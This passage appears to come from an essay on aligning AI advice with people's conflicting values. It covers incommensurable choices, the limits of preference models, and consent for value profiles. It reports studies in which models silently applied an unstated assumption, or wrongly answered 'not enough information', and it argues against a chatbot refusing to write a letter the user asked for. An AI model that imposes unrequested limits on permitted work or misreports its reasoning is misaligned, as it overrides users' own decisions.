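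### Choices without correct weights

Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, any improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice, yet a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

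The same small-improvement test works for the job offer:

1. The woman prefers neither "stay" nor "go".
2. She prefers "go" with an extra $500 a year to "go" without it.
3. She still doesn't prefer the improved "go" to "stay".

If "stay" and "go" were equally good, the extra $500 would make "go" the better option. She doesn't think it does, so they are not equal.

Some philosophers reply that she doesn't know which option is better. Kangyu Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, answers with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare, he could still have been torn. Others reply that "better" is vague, like "bald". *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test can't distinguish vagueness from real incomparability.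 The test also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, shows that someone who assumes all options can be ranked could reverse the argument and conclude that transitivity fails.

These disputes matter less for training than for philosophy. If the person lacks information, more of it would help. But if "better" is vague, the options are incommensurable, or her preferences are not transitive, no single set of weights is right for her.

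Wang adopts a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. Suppose the woman considers any weight on security from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable. The table uses the earlier scores for "stay", "go" and the weekend trial and adds two improved offers.

| Option | Security | Achievement | Total, security weight 0.4 | Total, security weight 0.6 |
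|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Go | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Go, with a signing bonus | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Go, with six months' pay guaranteed | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Weekend trial | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The signing bonus makes "go" more attractive, but "stay" still wins when security has a weight of 0.6. The guarantee settles the choice. The weekend trial also beats both original options across the whole range of weights, although it isn't a Pareto improvement. So a conflict without correct weights can still have a clear answer if someone thinks of the right option.

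Wang suggests building this into AI agents by giving each agent several reward models with slightly different weights. The agent would act when the models all agree and treat the choice as hard when they don't. Wang hasn't tested the idea, and someone would have to decide what range of weights to allow. A wider range would make more choices count as hard, from almost none with a single weight to almost all with every weight from 0 to 1.

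### What choices can and can't reveal

According to Wang, preference data are unreliable for hard choices because the same recorded choice can have several explanations. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have found the two incommensurable and picked arbitrarily, or may have thought about it until a preference formed. Adding an "incommensurable" button would help only if people could tell incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty, and most annotators could not do the conceptual work this requires. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can make a fully rational person look less than rational.

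Wang's argument is about systems that decide by maximising a score, and Wang accepts that it may not apply directly to chatbots, which can write that a choice is hard. But DPO and Bayesian Pairwise Merging both assume that a person's choices reflect a single reward, so the argument applies to how these methods train chatbots.

Researchers who model choices as noisy trade-offs can plausibly describe a torn person as someone whose options are nearly equal and whose choices are partly random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the standard model Boltzmann rationality, and with two options it is the Bradley–Terry model. The model also explains why a small improvement to one option seems not to settle the choice. If "stay" and "go" have equal rewards and the temperature is 0.5, adding 0.1 to the reward for "go" raises the person's chance of choosing it only from 50% to 55%.

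However, the model also predicts that she would choose "go" with the bonus over the same job without it only 55% of the time, when almost anyone would take the money. Suppose she takes the bonus 99% of the time and splits evenly between "stay" and the original "go". Bradley–Terry then implies that she would also choose the improved "go" over "stay" 99% of the time. If she does so only 55% of the time, the model cannot fit her choices, however much data is collected.

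The noisy-choice view can still hold if the noise affects her weights instead of her final choice. Suppose her security weight varies evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 from one occasion to the next. With the scores in the table, she would always take the signing bonus over no bonus, split evenly between "stay" and the original "go", and choose "go" with the bonus over "stay" 78% of the time. This model can describe a torn person's choices quite well, but her choices can't show whether the variation is error around one true weight or movement within a range she considers reasonable. Bayesian Pairwise Merging would estimate a single weight near 0.5 in either case.

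More detailed answers can narrow the gap. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) added "can't decide" as a third response while keeping an underlying utility function. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) let people choose more than one option, and found at least one indifference in 83% of the preferences it recovered for one group of subjects. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted a mixture of several rankings to repeated choices by seven language models across four tasks. The mixture often explained inconsistent choices better than a single ranking did. The same method could be tried on a person who answers enough repeated questions.

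But a person's answer can depend on how the question is asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment by Tversky and colleagues about two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. When 104 people chose directly, 48% picked the programme that did more about pollution. Another 170 people instead gave the figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied the same choice. If the woman's trade-off shifted this much between two sensible ways of asking, it would be hard to say which version of it a model should learn.

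Learned weights are still useful for some choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward in narrow settings where people are willing to trade their values off, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. A model can safely learn how much detail the woman likes in a recipe. The case for leaving a choice to her is strongest when reasonable weights lead to opposite answers, a mistake would be serious and there is time to ask, as with the job offer. Wang notes that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice back to its driver, and that it's fine to pick at random between Lisbon and Barcelona.

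### Whether some preferences have more authority

A method could avoid the problem of weights by ranking the person's preferences instead. For example, what she wants on reflection might count for more than what she does under stress. The danger is that whoever builds the system decides which preferences belong to her better self.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, start with someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what the person values. Evans et al. assume people discount delayed outcomes hyperbolically, so an outcome $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1 + kd)$ of its full value. With $k = 1$ and steps of one day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, the person switches and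 takes the $100.

Their program infers a person's utilities, beliefs and discounting together. In one test, the person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, after a detour that avoided the shop. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of 7 points. This nearly even split only weakly supports the program's conclusion, but it shows that many people don't treat the most frequent choice as the preferred one.

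The woman's case could look similar. Suppose resigning would cost her 3 units at once, in stress and lost pay, and bring her 5 units a month later. With $k = 1$ and steps of one month, the plan looks worthwhile a month ahead:

$$-\tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{5}{3} \approx 0.17.$$

On the day itself, the discounted total for going is $-3 + \tfrac52 = -0.5$, so she stays. If this happened every month, she would choose "stay" every time, but the method would count "go" as her real preference because the undiscounted total is $+2$.

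That might be right, or she might think seriously about her rent only when she is about to resign, in which case her decision on the day is the better informed one. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few actions often fit several explanations. When their participants knew nothing about the person's tastes or knowledge, they explained the trips by false beliefs or plain preference more often than by temptation. The method can estimate how much she discounts the future, but the model assumes from the start that her undiscounted preferences deserve more authority, so the method can't show that they do.

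Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a more modest kind of authority, based on what a person would want if better informed. An assistant can tell her that the start-up has only three months of cash left without a theory of who she ought to be. But not every change in her preferences comes from better information. After a year at the start-up she might care less about security, and neither her earlier nor her later self would be mistaken. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the norms of good assistance instead of trying to satisfy her preferences. On a hard choice, it should help her make an informed decision and remain agnostic about which option is best. They also warn against systems that steer people into particular careers before those people have formed a preference.

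They also say that a person's values can take priority over immediate requests, which leaves more room for a system to impose its own view. Wang objects that norms like these can conflict too, with no correct weights between them. If the woman asks for help with a resignation letter after saying that her family comes first, a brief question before writing it seems defensible, but refusing to write it would mean enforcing one of her values against her own decision.

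*Constructive Alignment* goes further and asks systems to support coherence among four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Its constraint limits the total disagreement between layers over time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Here $D_t$ is large when the layers recommend incompatible actions at time $t$, $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of later conflicts, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of conflict the designers will tolerate. The sum falls whichever layer changes to resolve the conflict, so a chatbot could reduce the woman's conflict by helping her find a safer way to build products or by persuading her that she never really wanted to lead a team. The constraint also treats being torn as something to limit, whereas Wang argues that we would distrust someone who found it easy to make the choice Sartre's student faced.

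The proposal has other constraints that partly address this. One limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, relative to a baseline the designers choose. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, would endorse how things went. But the paper cites research showing that people value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. The woman might therefore endorse the result whether she stayed or went, so either outcome would meet the endorsement requirement.

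*Constructive Alignment* proposes that the system keep options open when a person's preferences conflict. For her, this could mean asking the start-up for another month. If the start-up needs an answer by Friday, though, waiting amounts to staying where she is. The paper is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and it calls its constraints normative choices that are "not uniquely correct".

### What a model can do short of deciding

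A model can still help a person a good deal without deciding for her, but the prompts in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments ruled out most of that help. They required the model to take a clear side even when the trade-offs were close, never call the options equally good, avoid mentioning value labels, and answer in two to four sentences. These rules probably made the responses easier to compare, but in a real product they would hide the conflict from the person who has it.

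The least demanding alternative is for the model to name the conflict. It might tell the woman that she seems to be weighing a steady income against work she would find more rewarding. This adds one sentence for her to read, and she might adopt the label even if it is wrong. The model should look for the conflict in her request before it applies her profile, because the selection rule can drop the value she is asking about.

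Models may not do this reliably unless someone asks them to. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) asked four models, all since superseded, questions about ranked lists of preferences. Some questions couldn't be answered from the information in the lists. When the lists didn't settle which of two bundles of items was better, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when the other bundle had 20 items. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped, but on one task it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer even when the question could be settled. Formal lists differ from requests for advice, but a chatbot could make both mistakes with the woman, by applying a rule without telling her or by calling an easy choice hard.

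Asking her a question takes more of her time, and she may not know the answer. Her judgement may also be unstable, or depend on how the question is worded. The most useful questions are those whose answers would change the advice. Given the scores in the table, asking whether the start-up would guarantee six months' pay could settle the matter, but asking about a small bonus could not. Asking how long her savings would last is better still, because she can look up the answer.

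Presenting both sides gives her the most information, but it takes the longest to read and still leaves the decision to her. The model may also argue one side less well, since the untrained models in the preference-paired fine-tuning experiments wrote weaker answers for bold people than for cautious ones. If she is exhausted and has to reply by Friday, getting no recommendation is a real drawback. The model could offer a conditional one, such as "stay if you couldn't manage four months without pay". She can also ask for a verdict, and a model that gives one should state how much weight it assumed she gives each value.

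Wang also argues for leaving heavy choices to people because, when they resolve a hard choice by deliberating, they partly decide what will matter to them from then on. A coin toss or a weighted total could select an option for the woman, but it wouldn't make her prefer that option. Some people would rather not deliberate over a job offer, and they should be able to delegate the decision. The model would then be acting on their choice to delegate, rather than inferring from old comparisons that they didn't need to be asked.

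### Persuasion and consent

Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that responses matched to a person's values are likely to persuade that person more. This is a reasonable expectation, but they didn't measure persuasion. The risk would be greatest for someone who is torn. In the first example, the evidence was 0.40 for staying and 0.35 for going. If a targeted message increased how strongly achievement favours going, from 0.7 to 0.81, the evidence for going would rise to 0.405 and exceed the evidence for staying.

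Someone who wants to influence her could use the same profile. A recruiter who knew that she valued achievement and caring could describe the start-up job as a chance to lead a team that looks after its members, and everything in that description might be true. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that no change to the method can remove this risk, because the ability to persuade comes with the ability to personalise. They suggest safeguards in how companies deploy such systems instead, such as telling users when content has been tailored to their values.

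They also think a value profile should be used only with informed, revocable consent, whether the profile comes from a questionnaire or from someone's behaviour. Consent is fairly easy to get with a questionnaire, since the woman knows she is answering questions about her values. A system that infers her values from old conversations would have to tell her so, and ideally show her the profile so she could correct it.

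How easily she can withdraw depends on the training method. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's adapters are trained on synthetic scenarios and are the same for everyone, so deleting her profile ends the personalisation. Bayesian Pairwise Merging makes a merged model for her, which can also be deleted. But if a developer has mixed her comparisons into the training data for a shared model, deleting her records doesn't remove their effect on its weights, and the developer might have to retrain it without them.

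Disclosure would also require changing the prompts, which tell the model to follow her selected values without naming them. A notice outside the response could say that the advice was tailored to achievement and caring. She could then ask the same question without the profile and see whether the recommendation changes.
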